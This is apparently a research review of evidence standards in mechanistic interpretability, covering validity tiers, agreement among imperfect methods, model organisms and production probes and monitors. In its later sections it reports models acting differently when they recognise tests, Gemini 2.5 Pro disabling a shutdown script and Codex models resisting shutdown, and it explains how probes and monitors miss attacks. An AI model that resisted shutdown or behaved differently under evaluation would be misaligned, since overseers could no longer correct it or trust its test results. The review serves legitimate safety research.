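Two further verdicts are outside the ladder. One is "underdetermined", which applies when the evidence fits two or more mechanisms about equally well. A claim with this label also keeps its tier. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict: Underdetermined* gives the example of a circuit that fills in variable names in Python documentation. The circuit might track which name belongs to which argument, or it might copy whatever is at a fixed distance. Patching results fit both accounts. Researchers could decide between them by changing the order of the names, since the accounts then predict different outputs.

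The framework expresses this in terms of probability. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Suppose a researcher initially thinks tracking is three times as probable as copying. If both accounts make the patching results equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, however many such results the researcher collects. If the output after reordering has a probability of 0.9 under tracking and 0.1 under copying, observing it raises the odds to 27 to 1.

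A claim is disconfirmed if its prediction fails, if the finding is an artefact of the method, or if the concept behind it proves unsound. In *Verdict: Disconfirmed*, the site applies this label to the claim that the Mary and John circuit is sufficient under resample ablation, which replaces activations with those from other prompts. It cites Miller and colleagues, who showed that the circuit's faithfulness can fall below 50% when the ablation changes. But Wang and colleagues had measured sufficiency with averages, and the site accepts that their result still holds for averages. Miller and colleagues also found scores well above 100% under the settings that best matched the original claim. The evidence therefore supports saying that the original result depends on the ablation, but not calling it an artefact.

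Mechanistic Validity classifies gender bias circuits less consistently. *Case Study: Gender Bias Circuits* concludes that the concept isn't defined well enough to have a circuit, because researchers can't separate it from a related phenomenon that uses the same components. That is the third kind of disconfirmation, which *Verdict: Disconfirmed* illustrates with a bias circuit, but the overview in the site's *Case Studies* lists these circuits as Proposed.

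### The verdict on the Mary and John circuit

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study: IOI Circuit* applies all five types of validity to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022. Its overall verdict is "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported".

| Type of validity | Rating | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Partial | Nobody tested whether the same heads matter for other grammatical tasks |
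| Measurement | Partial | The 87% faithfulness score has no confidence interval or standard for comparison |
| Internal | Causally suggestive | Effects on other tasks and the side effects of ablation remain untested |
| External | Weak | There are no tests of steering or of other models |
| Interpretive | Strong | Other circuits may explain the same behaviour |

The circuit passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency, provided researchers ablate by replacing activations with their averages. It stays on tier 2 mainly because nobody has shown that it is specific to its task. The case study presents this gap as a grid of three circuits to ablate and four tasks to test afterwards, with only one of the 12 cells filled. If ablating the Mary and John circuit also damaged the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, the circuit's heads might do general grammatical work. Neuroscientists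 address this problem by looking for a double dissociation. Here, ablating the Mary and John circuit would have to harm its own task but not verb agreement, and ablating the verb agreement circuit would have to do the reverse.

This list of missing experiments is useful but partly out of date. The case study notes that researchers had not ablated the circuit at intermediate strengths, but Ahmad and colleagues have now varied the strength of an intervention and measured how several of the circuit's heads respond. The case study also treats it as unknown whether the circuit exists in other models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite two relevant 2024 studies, in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across tasks and model sizes even when the components changed.

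Several of the numbers are unreliable:

- **The 87%.** The case study uses this figure both for the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers alone and for the drop when researchers ablate the circuit. Wang and colleagues measured the first. The two can differ greatly in a network with backup routes, such as the film-review network with two identical units.
- **The effect of one head.** According to the case study, removing one name mover lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, or a third of its average of 3.56. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three lowered it by only 5%.
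- **The overlap between methods.** The case study gives an "estimated" overlap of about 0.61 between patching and an analysis of the parameters. It also notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison of the two.

The ratings are also quite lenient. Mechanistic Validity's falsifiability criterion (C1) requires that, before collecting data, researchers name a result that would refute the claim and set a threshold for it. Wang and colleagues did not do this, but the case study gives them an "implicit pass" because their predictions were concrete enough to fail. That judgment is reasonable, but it is looser than the criterion. Since the framework puts construct validity first, a strict grader could hold the circuit at tier 1.

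The verdict also lacks the label "underdetermined", although the case study says, crediting Méloux and colleagues, that other circuits with different heads are about equally faithful. But the least similar pair of circuits they found for this task usually disagreed with the full model, so at least that pair is weak evidence of a rival mechanism. The grader should either accept the evidence and apply the label or stop counting it as a reason for doubt.

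### Conflicting grades on the site

The site's pages also disagree about the rules and about individual claims.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tier is higher? | Triangulated | Mechanistically supported |
| Has any published claim reached Validated? | Yes, two results about toy models | No |
| Which tier has the circuit for choosing a later year reached? | Mechanistically supported | Causally suggestive |
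| Does Mechanistically supported require evidence that the effect is specific? | Yes | No, necessity and sufficiency are enough |
| Does Triangulated require agreement between methods? | Yes | No |

*The Five Validity Types* gives the second answer to the first two questions, which conflicts with the answers in *Verdicts* and *Case Studies*. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* gives the looser rule for the third tier, and *Verdict Anatomy* gives the looser rule for the fourth. These differences change the grades. For example, the Mary and John circuit passes for necessity and sufficiency, so the looser rule would put it on tier 3. The site may have revised only some pages, but a reader can't tell which version applies.

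The same two pages also seem to give different verdicts on the claim that the layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small helps match verbs to subjects. *Verdict Anatomy* uses it as an example of a mechanistically supported claim. In *How to Write a Verdict Statement*, the verdict is causally suggestive "pending baselines", and nobody has yet ablated the MLP. Under the main rules, that would leave the claim on tier 1.

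Some of the example verdicts seem to be illustrations of the format rather than real assessments. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* reports that ablating the Mary and John circuit reduces the logit difference by 0.73, with an absolute effect of 2.1. If 0.73 is a proportion of the model's logit difference of 3.56, the absolute effect would be 2.6, not 2.1. The example in *Verdict Tier 3* is more misleading. It calls the three name movers necessary, although the task survives without them, and says they recover 87% of the behaviour, which is the figure for the whole 26-head circuit. It also gives them a specificity score of 14.2, but the case study says that nobody has tested specificity.

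*Verdict Tier 4* gives an overlap of 0.72 for induction heads, but the claim names only two heads. Two methods would have to select at least 18 distinct components in total for the overlap to round to 0.72. The page gives no source for the number.

The thresholds are matters of judgment too. They include a specificity index above 10, a reliability of 0.7 and, in one worked example, 70% recovery of the behaviour. The pages that set them don't report how often true or false claims would pass. Other reasonable tests can give a very different impression. Mechanistic Validity puts the circuit for choosing a later year on tier 3 or tier 2, but the circuit failed all three of the strict tests that Shi and colleagues applied.

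Even the best example in the top tier has weaknesses. For the model that does modular addition, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* counts failure at multiplication as the test of the claim's boundary. A network trained only on addition would fail at multiplication whether or not it used the Fourier method, so the test provides little evidence about the mechanism. Palumbo and colleagues showed that how well an explanation of such a model fits also depends on what counts as a match.

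No published study seems to have tested whether claims on higher tiers hold up more often. Joshi and colleagues collected some of the data for such a test, recording for each of their 186 claims whether others had replicated the finding and how far its wording went beyond what the method supported. But they did not publish a comparison of the two, and the code for it in their analysis script is disabled.

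To test the tiers, researchers would need graders to assign them from the original papers alone, without knowing what happened later, and would then compare replication rates between tiers. They would need many claims, because if 8 of 10 claims on tier 3 replicated and 5 of 10 on tier 2, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. They would also have to check that different graders choose the same tier for the same claim, which is doubtful because the site's own pages conflict with each other.

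### Other schemes from 2026

Joshi and colleagues' three rungs order some of the evidence differently from Mechanistic Validity, which treats necessity as the first causal result and sufficiency as a later one. Joshi and colleagues put "is sufficient for" on the second rung and necessity on the third, because they take necessity to mean that a particular output would have been different without the component. A researcher who ablates a circuit and calls it necessary has therefore overstated the result by their rules, but has a good case for tier 2 under Mechanistic Validity.

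A scheme from a neighbouring field makes stricter demands. Many studies conclude that language models process language somewhat as brains do, because a model's activations help to predict recordings of brain activity. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that prediction isn't enough and proposes four gates:

1. The model's activations predict new brain recordings better than simple features of the text do, and better than control features such as activations shifted in time.
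2. The pattern of similarity between model and brain resembles the pattern between one brain and another.
3. Removing a proposed mechanism from the activations makes predictions worse for the matching brain signals in particular.
4. The match comes close to the limit set by how well brain recordings agree with each other.

The final decision is a product in which every term is 0 or 1:

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

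The first four terms of the product are the gates, c is 1 if the result survives the controls, and ρ is 1 if the result replicates. Failing any one of these tests makes the product 0. None of the 146 comparisons passed, but when Jia ignored the stricter controls, 196 of 414 results at the first gate beat the simple features.

Such a complete rejection could mean that the gates are impossible to pass, so Jia ran positive controls. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four gates. When Jia compared real brain recordings with one another, they passed checks on the second and fourth gates in all nine summaries of one dataset but in none of the nine for another. The scheme can detect a match, but it may miss some real ones. Researchers could test Mechanistic Validity the same way, by grading claims about networks with planted circuits, where they know which claims are true.

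Bugaud's Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure has three stages instead of tiers and includes guidance on how many samples each stage needs. It also requires pre-registration, whereas graders using Mechanistic Validity usually assign a tier after seeing the results.

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed five principles that researchers should revisit repeatedly rather than work through once. The first is to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They cite work in which individual SAE features changed between training runs while the subspaces they occupied stayed much the same. A claim about one of those features could not move up the ladder because it would lack consistency. Under the five principles, the researcher would restate the claim in terms of the subspace and continue the investigation.

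They also give an example from neuroscience that complicates the second tier. When researchers temporarily silence a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing gets worse at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. Sudden silencing also disrupts the areas that receive the region's signals, so the region would seem necessary for singing by the first method but not by the second. If one well-controlled ablation were enough to reach a tier, a claim that the region is necessary could be promoted too early.

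### A tier or a list of tests

The alternative to assigning a tier is to report which tests a claim passed. Shi and colleagues did this for six circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* does it with an AI tool that checks an explanation against a list of requirements. A toy explanation of the Mary and John circuit passed most of them, including necessity and sufficiency. It failed two because nobody had repeated the search from different starting points or explored what happens when two components are equally good candidates for removal, so a researcher can see what to do next.

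A tier alone doesn't show why a claim received it. One circuit may be on tier 2 because nobody tested it on other tasks, and another because ablating it damaged performance on every task. The second claim is much weaker, but it gets the same grade. Mechanistic Validity addresses this by requiring every verdict to name the criteria met, the gaps and the scope. The full verdict is then a tier and a list of tests, with most of the useful information in the list.

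The tier keeps a claim from ranking higher just because it has more supporting results. In a simple count, a claim with 12 correlational results and no intervention would look better than a claim with four results that include a well-controlled ablation. The ladder ranks the second claim higher, which is right if the claim is causal. A tier may also help readers from outside the field, who may be unable to judge which of 27 criteria matter most. But these readers are also the most likely to remember only the label, and they would not know that the claim would have received a different one on another page of the same site.

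For now, a short fixed list that marks each test as passed, failed or not run is safer than tiers, because it doesn't depend on a ranking that nobody has checked. Researchers could compare the two formats by giving one group of readers the tiers of some published claims and another group the lists, then asking both to predict which claims held up in later experiments.

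## Whether agreement among imperfect methods can replace one validated method

Mechanistic Validity ranks a claim higher when methods with different assumptions agree on it. But for most claims about ordinary language models, nobody knows how often these methods are wrong, because nobody knows the right answers. Some researchers would rely on agreement anyway. Others would trust one validated method over several untested ones, and would validate it by measuring its error rates on networks whose mechanism they already know.

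### The case for each side

The argument for relying on agreement is that methods fail for different reasons. A probe misleads if the network never uses the information the probe finds. A patch misleads if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. An analysis of the parameters misleads if the inputs that would make those parameters matter never occur. If all three methods support a false claim, three separate errors must have led to the same wrong answer.

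Supporters of agreement between methods can also object that researchers measure a method's error rate on test networks, and the method may do worse on the model they care about. Someone who uses only that method would have no way of noticing. A conflicting result from a second method would at least be a warning.

The argument against relying on agreement is that several methods can make the same mistake. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mentions that a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated even though they differ in important ways. Most photographs of dogs show fur, so several methods that rely on ordinary photographs could agree that a fur detector detects dogs.

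Critics also object that researchers cannot combine error rates they have not measured. If a method supports nearly every claim it is used to test, its support for any one claim is almost no evidence. Comparing a method's results with published circuits does not reliably measure its error rate, because researchers found those circuits with other unvalidated methods. Gupta and colleagues say such human-curated circuits are expensive and may be unreliable as a standard.

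### Seven arguments about curve detectors

*Zoom In* is an early and unusually thorough attempt to support one claim in several ways. The claim is that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves, with each neuron responding to its own orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments:

1. When researchers adjust an image to make the neuron as active as possible, they get a curve.
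2. The photographs that activate the neuron most strongly show curves in the expected orientation.
3. In artificial images, the neuron responds to curves near that orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When researchers gradually rotate a photograph that activates the neuron, its activity fades and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active.
5. The parameters leading into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves, because simpler curve detectors excite it at each point along the expected path.
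6. The later neurons that use its output detect shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. When researchers build a circuit by hand from this account, its neurons respond much like the real ones.

The tests with optimised images, photographs, artificial images and rotation all record how the neuron responds to pictures, so they are not fully independent. The rotation test also reuses the photographs. But the tests compensate for one another's weaknesses. Photographs of curves may have something else in common, whereas artificial images let researchers change only the curve. Researchers choose the artificial images, but optimisation can produce a pattern that nobody thought to test.

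The arguments from parameters use different data, but to interpret a neuron's connections, researchers have to know what the neighbouring neurons detect, and they normally learn that from optimised images and photographs. The handmade circuit depends on both kinds of evidence, because its design follows the researchers' reading of the parameters, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the handmade neurons with the real ones by showing them artificial curves. The seven arguments therefore come from about two separate sources of evidence, and the handmade circuit is a demanding test of whether those sources are consistent.

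The arguments also support different parts of the claim, and the follow-up article *Curve Detectors* separates three of them. Optimised images show that curves cause the neurons to fire. Artificial images show that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. To show that the neurons detect nothing else, the researchers classified photographs that activate them. Counting positive results would hide a failure on one part. For example, another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so it could pass any number of tests with pictures of cats without being a cat detector.

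Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons may occasionally fire for something other than a curve, and they do not understand many of the smaller connections. The evidence that the neurons detect curves is strong, but there is less evidence of how much the classifier depends on them. None of the seven arguments involves removing the neurons to see which images the classifier then gets wrong. Olah and colleagues say the arguments seem to meet the standards of evidence used in neuroscience, but they do not estimate how often each argument would support a false claim.

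### What three positive results are worth

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on those missing estimates. Suppose researchers consider 1,000 claims, 200 of which are true, and each method supports 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones.

One method supports 160 true claims (200 × 0.8) and 240 false ones (800 × 0.3). The probability that a supported claim is true is therefore

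160 / (160 + 240) = 0.40

If three methods make their mistakes independently, all three support 200 × 0.8³ = 102.4 true claims and 800 × 0.3³ = 21.6 false ones:

102.4 / (102.4 + 21.6) = 0.83

Now suppose the methods share a fault that makes all three support the same 20% of false claims. Each method still supports 30% of false claims overall, so its rate r on the remaining 80% has to satisfy

0.2 + 0.8r = 0.3

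This gives r = 0.125. The share of false claims that all three support is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2016, or about 161 of the 800:

102.4 / (102.4 + 161.25) = 0.39

A claim is slightly less likely to be true after three positive results than after one, because requiring two more positive results removes 36% of the true claims that one method would accept but only 33% of the false ones. This calculation assumes that the methods miss true claims independently. If they all missed the same true claims, the probability that a claim is true after three positive results would be 0.50.

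A single validated method that supports 80% of true claims but only 2% of false ones does much better:

160 / (160 + 16) = 0.91

The table adds three more cases.

| Evidence for the claim | True claims accepted, of 200 | False claims accepted, of 800 | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 160 | 240 | 0.40 |
| Three independent methods | 102 | 22 | 0.83 |
| Four independent methods | 82 | 6 | 0.93 |
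| Three methods, shared fault on 5% of false claims | 102 | 54 | 0.66 |
| Three methods, shared fault on 20% of false claims | 102 | 161 | 0.39 |
| At least three of six independent methods | 197 | 205 | 0.49 |
| One validated method | 160 | 16 | 0.91 |

Requiring four independent methods to agree gives more certainty than using the validated method alone, but it rejects 59% of true claims instead of 20%. The row with six methods covers a researcher who tries all six and reports only that three agreed. A reader who assumes the researcher planned to use just those three would put the probability that the claim is true at 0.83 instead of 0.49.

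The calculation also supports the objection about unmeasured error rates. If each of three independent methods supports 60% of false claims, a claim that all three support has only a 0.37 probability of being true. A researcher who has not measured that rate cannot tell this case from the one that gives 0.83.

The validated method has a similar weakness, because its 2% false positive rate has to hold for the real model. If the rate there is about 4%, the method is no better than three independent ones, and at 10% the probability that a claim it supports is true falls to 0.67. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 2%, researchers would need to test the method on about 150 false claims without a mistake.

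### The exchange under Furman's post

A 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, was about whether anyone can measure such a rate in a realistic setting. It followed a short post by Zach Furman about why interpretability researchers should be more careful than other machine learning researchers. Someone who trains a model to classify images can rely on a public benchmark to expose a bad idea. No benchmark shows whether an account of a network's internals is right, so Furman told researchers that "you must design your own guardrails" and that, before publishing, they should ask how they could be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it.

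Furman's example was *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a computer chip whose workings are fully known. According to Furman, the methods, which included ablation and measuring what individual parts respond to, produced plausible accounts that entirely missed how the chip works. This is a problem for *Zoom In*, which appealed to the standards of neuroscience, although reading an algorithm from the parameters and rebuilding it by hand goes beyond the methods Furman lists.

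A commenter, evidently one of InterpBench's four authors, drew a different lesson from the chip and suggested requiring that methods be tested on networks with known answers. Researchers would then have to build a sufficiently realistic test network rather than remove every source of doubt. The commenter thought InterpBench could be improved and similar tests could be built for probes and other methods.

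Furman agreed that this was a good direction for research but saw a trade-off. Researchers who train a network realistically cannot be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, either the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. Furman thought the problem might be solvable but did not think researchers could yet trust such a benchmark enough to give up ordinary scientific care.

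A third participant objected that interpretability was not answering any important questions for AI safety, and that researchers can already predict a network's behaviour adequately by running it. This objection is about whether the research is useful, and it does not affect what evidence is needed to show that a claim is true.

The two main speakers disagreed less than their opening positions suggest. Neither claimed that agreement between methods is enough, and both wanted more tests with known answers. They differed on how far such tests can replace other precautions. Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as having both a known circuit and realistic parameters. But its transformers had unusually small gradients, which may have disadvantaged one of the methods they compared, so Furman's concern about realism applies to at least part of that benchmark.

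### Test models that may be too easy

Evidence from 2026 also supports Furman's concern. Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which in this field are language models trained to have an undesired or unnatural behaviour. They know what the behaviour is, but usually not which internal mechanism produces it. They normally create these models by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the behaviour or on documents about it. Interpretability methods can then easily identify the behaviour.

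Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, investigated whether this kind of training makes the task unrealistically easy. They mixed the material for the behaviour into the model's original post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. This is closer to how a model might really acquire a bad habit. *The Model Organism Lottery* covers 54 model organisms and four methods:

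- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations;
- steering with differences between activations;
- the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model directly into scores for possible next words;
- SAEs.

Training choices strongly and unpredictably affected how easily these methods revealed the behaviour, even after the researchers allowed for how strongly each model showed it. The more realistic training often made the behaviour harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that there is substantial doubt about whether current model organisms are valid test cases, and say their own training method is only a partial solution.

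Error rates measured on ordinary model organisms may understate the error rates on a real model, and adding more methods would not necessarily help. If fine-tuning leaves obvious traces in the activations, several methods can succeed because of those traces and then all fail on a model without them. Their agreement on the model organisms would not show that they can catch one another's errors on other models.

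### What makes a second method independent

Methods with different names can test the same thing. Joshi and colleagues put linear probes, concept activation vectors (directions fitted to examples of a concept) and the logit lens in one family, because all three test whether a model's activations encode something. If all three find a concept, their agreement supports the claim that the concept is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

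A long list of scores can also depend on one measurement. In a survey from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods, and write that "no single dimension suffices". They want a method to do well on all five:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions;
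- completeness, or how much of the behaviour it explains;
- stability when researchers change the random seed, the settings or the wording of prompts;
- causal validity, or whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

This is a good defence against researchers who report only their best score. But four of the five dimensions include at least one measure based on the same quantity:

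s = score of the intact model − score after replacing the component's activations

Suppose an intervention opens a normally inactive route and so produces s = 2 on every prompt for one task, and s = 0 on every control task. Three of the proposed measures would then give these results:

- Behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which s is large enough to matter, is 100%.
- Consistency across paraphrases is 1 − variance(s) / mean(s²) = 1 − 0/4 = 1.
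- Specificity, the effect on the task divided by the total effect on all tasks, is 2/2 = 1.

All three scores are perfect because of the same mistake. Independent support would require at least one result from a source other than that intervention, such as the component's parameters or a prediction about the model's behaviour on new prompts.

Methods can share blind spots as well as false alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations. If there were one such circuit, equally likely to be anywhere in the model, three perfect methods applied to that same 30% would miss it 70% of the time. If each method examined its own random 30%, all three would miss it 34% of the time (0.7³).

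The most direct test of whether two methods err independently is to run both on claims with known answers. Researchers could use a few hundred claims about planted circuits or random networks and count the mistakes the methods share. If each method supports 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both should support the same false claim 9% of the time. With the shared fault from the calculation, it would be about 21%. Benchmarks usually report each method's results separately, which cannot reveal a shared fault.

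Another check comes from psychology. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods. Two methods should agree more when they measure the same trait than when they measure different ones. Suppose patching and an analysis of parameters select similar heads for the Mary and John task. Researchers should also compare the heads that patching selects for that task with the heads that the parameter analysis selects for choosing a later year. If this overlap is as large as the first, both methods may favour heads that matter for both tasks.

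Independence also depends on how researchers apply the methods. If they use one method to choose ten attention heads and apply the second only to those ten, the second method can't reveal that they chose the wrong heads. They can avoid this by fixing the settings and what counts as agreement in advance, then running each method on the whole model.

### When to rely on validation, agreement or both

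Validating one method is the better choice when the same question comes up many times and realistic cases with known answers are available. For example, the developers of a probe used as an alarm can collect inputs with and without the behaviour it should detect and count its errors. Training two more probes on the same inputs would probably add little. The developers still have to repeat the count when the model or its inputs change.

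Agreement between methods is more useful for a claim about one mechanism in one ordinary model, where no realistic test case exists. The claim about curve detectors is an example. The experiments supporting it could each have exposed a different error, and some used different data. Agreement among such experiments can justify considerable confidence, but not a precise probability. Three similar patching experiments would justify less confidence.

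Neither agreement among imperfect methods nor a single validated method can decide between explanations that predict the same results. For example, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues gave competing accounts of small networks trained on a type of abstract arithmetic. Barez and colleagues report that in 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that includes them. A method with a 2% error rate for finding the right neurons would not have settled the dispute, because it was about what the neurons compute.

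The two approaches can also be combined, since validation can measure the error rates needed to interpret agreement. Researchers could first test several methods on networks with planted circuits, on random networks and on model organisms trained in different ways. They would record how often each method is wrong and how often two methods are both wrong about the same claim, and drop any method that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. They would then apply the remaining methods to the real model, with the analysis fixed in advance. If methods that agreed on the test networks disagree on the real model, the test networks were probably unrepresentative, and researchers should give the measured error rates less weight.

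The result should be a range, because the measured errors may not carry over to the real model. With the illustrative numbers, a researcher could report that three positive results give a probability of 0.83 if the methods' errors are independent, 0.66 if a shared fault affects 5% of false claims, and 0.39 if it affects 20%. This would show that the conclusion depends mainly on how many false claims the shared fault affects, and that measuring this would help more than adding a fourth method of the same kind.

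## Practical usefulness as an alternative test

Researchers can also judge a claim about model internals by whether it helps them do something measurable, such as catch an attack or change a model's behaviour. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind now works this way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They want to judge even ambitious work on internals by its results on tasks, because they have found it easy to fool themselves without this check.

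### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping to get a readable description of any activation. They judged the SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with only a few active features. New designs improved that score, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE was useful. Nanda and colleagues feel that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, they learned little about whether their hope was justified.

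The team learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of which people and places it can recall facts about. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset for it, and it cut back its work on SAEs.

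Their main example of useful work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

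Researchers sometimes don't need to look inside the model. In another experiment that Nanda and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may hold only for Gemini.

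### What counts as a good task

The team's long-term concern is future models, which nobody can study yet, so it uses proxy tasks on current ones. For example, researchers who want to be able to test future models might try to stop a current model from acting differently when it recognises a test. A task is a good proxy if succeeding at it would convince researchers that they were closer to their goal. Nanda and colleagues warn that a team can optimise too hard for its proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, like "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

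The proxy can also be a prediction about an intervention. If a single direction in activation space controls refusal, then removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. Harding's tests for use follow the same logic, so the pragmatic view overlaps with stricter evidence standards. The two differ mainly in what they suggest researchers should study. Nanda and colleagues expect more justification for work on very small models, including GPT-2 small, because the findings may be quirks that do not generalise. Anyone wanting to improve the account of the Mary and John circuit would need a convincing reason why it matters and a task to measure progress.

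### A probe that fails on long prompts

Five of the eight people who wrote the DeepMind post also worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one gives every token a score and averages the scores over the n tokens of the prompt:

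prompt score = (score of token 1 + … + score of token n) / n

This probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts, which might be acceptable in a first filter that uses little compute. But it missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, where whole code repositories surrounded the harmful request. Kramár and colleagues trained it without long prompts because training on them takes a lot of compute.

The failure comes from averaging scores over all tokens. Suppose an attack consists of 100 tokens that score 4 each, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. If the attack is inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code with no attack in it.

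Taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average would catch the attack but cause false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens will set off the alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens will do so 59% of the time. One probe that used maximums flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

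| Detector | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, harmless long prompts | Missed attacks disguised in a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
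| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. Google drew on the results for the probes it has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Which probe works best depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into a weighted average, with stated weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. However, the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, and this difference changes at least one comparison. The averaging probe has a published error of 6.2%, while a probe that takes the maximum of a moving average has 8.6%. The second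 probe's error is higher because it raises many more false alarms, although it misses only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts. Under the stated weights, the order would reverse, with errors of 12.3% for the averaging probe and 8.5% for the other. A claim that a monitor "works" therefore needs a definition of success as well as a test.

### Monitors as one layer among several

A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, as long as something else checks them. The selected probe missed 8.6% of attacks in short prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. At those rates, if 100 out of a million short requests were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

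Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. They estimate that such a combination can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request.

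OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The first layer is activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the monitors. A developer can run all these tests without knowing what a probe's direction represents.

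Anthropic's production monitors include tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Lindsey still calls for faster work on improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations, because monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

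The evidence needed for a monitor depends on its role. If it supplements other checks, developers mainly need to know how many additional cases it catches and how many false alarms it adds. If it is the primary defence, they need to know how often it misses the most dangerous behaviour, and they may have few real examples to test it on. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

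### When success carries over

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would fail at the real goal. For example, a probe meant to detect cyberattacks might respond to harmful intent or only to hacking vocabulary.

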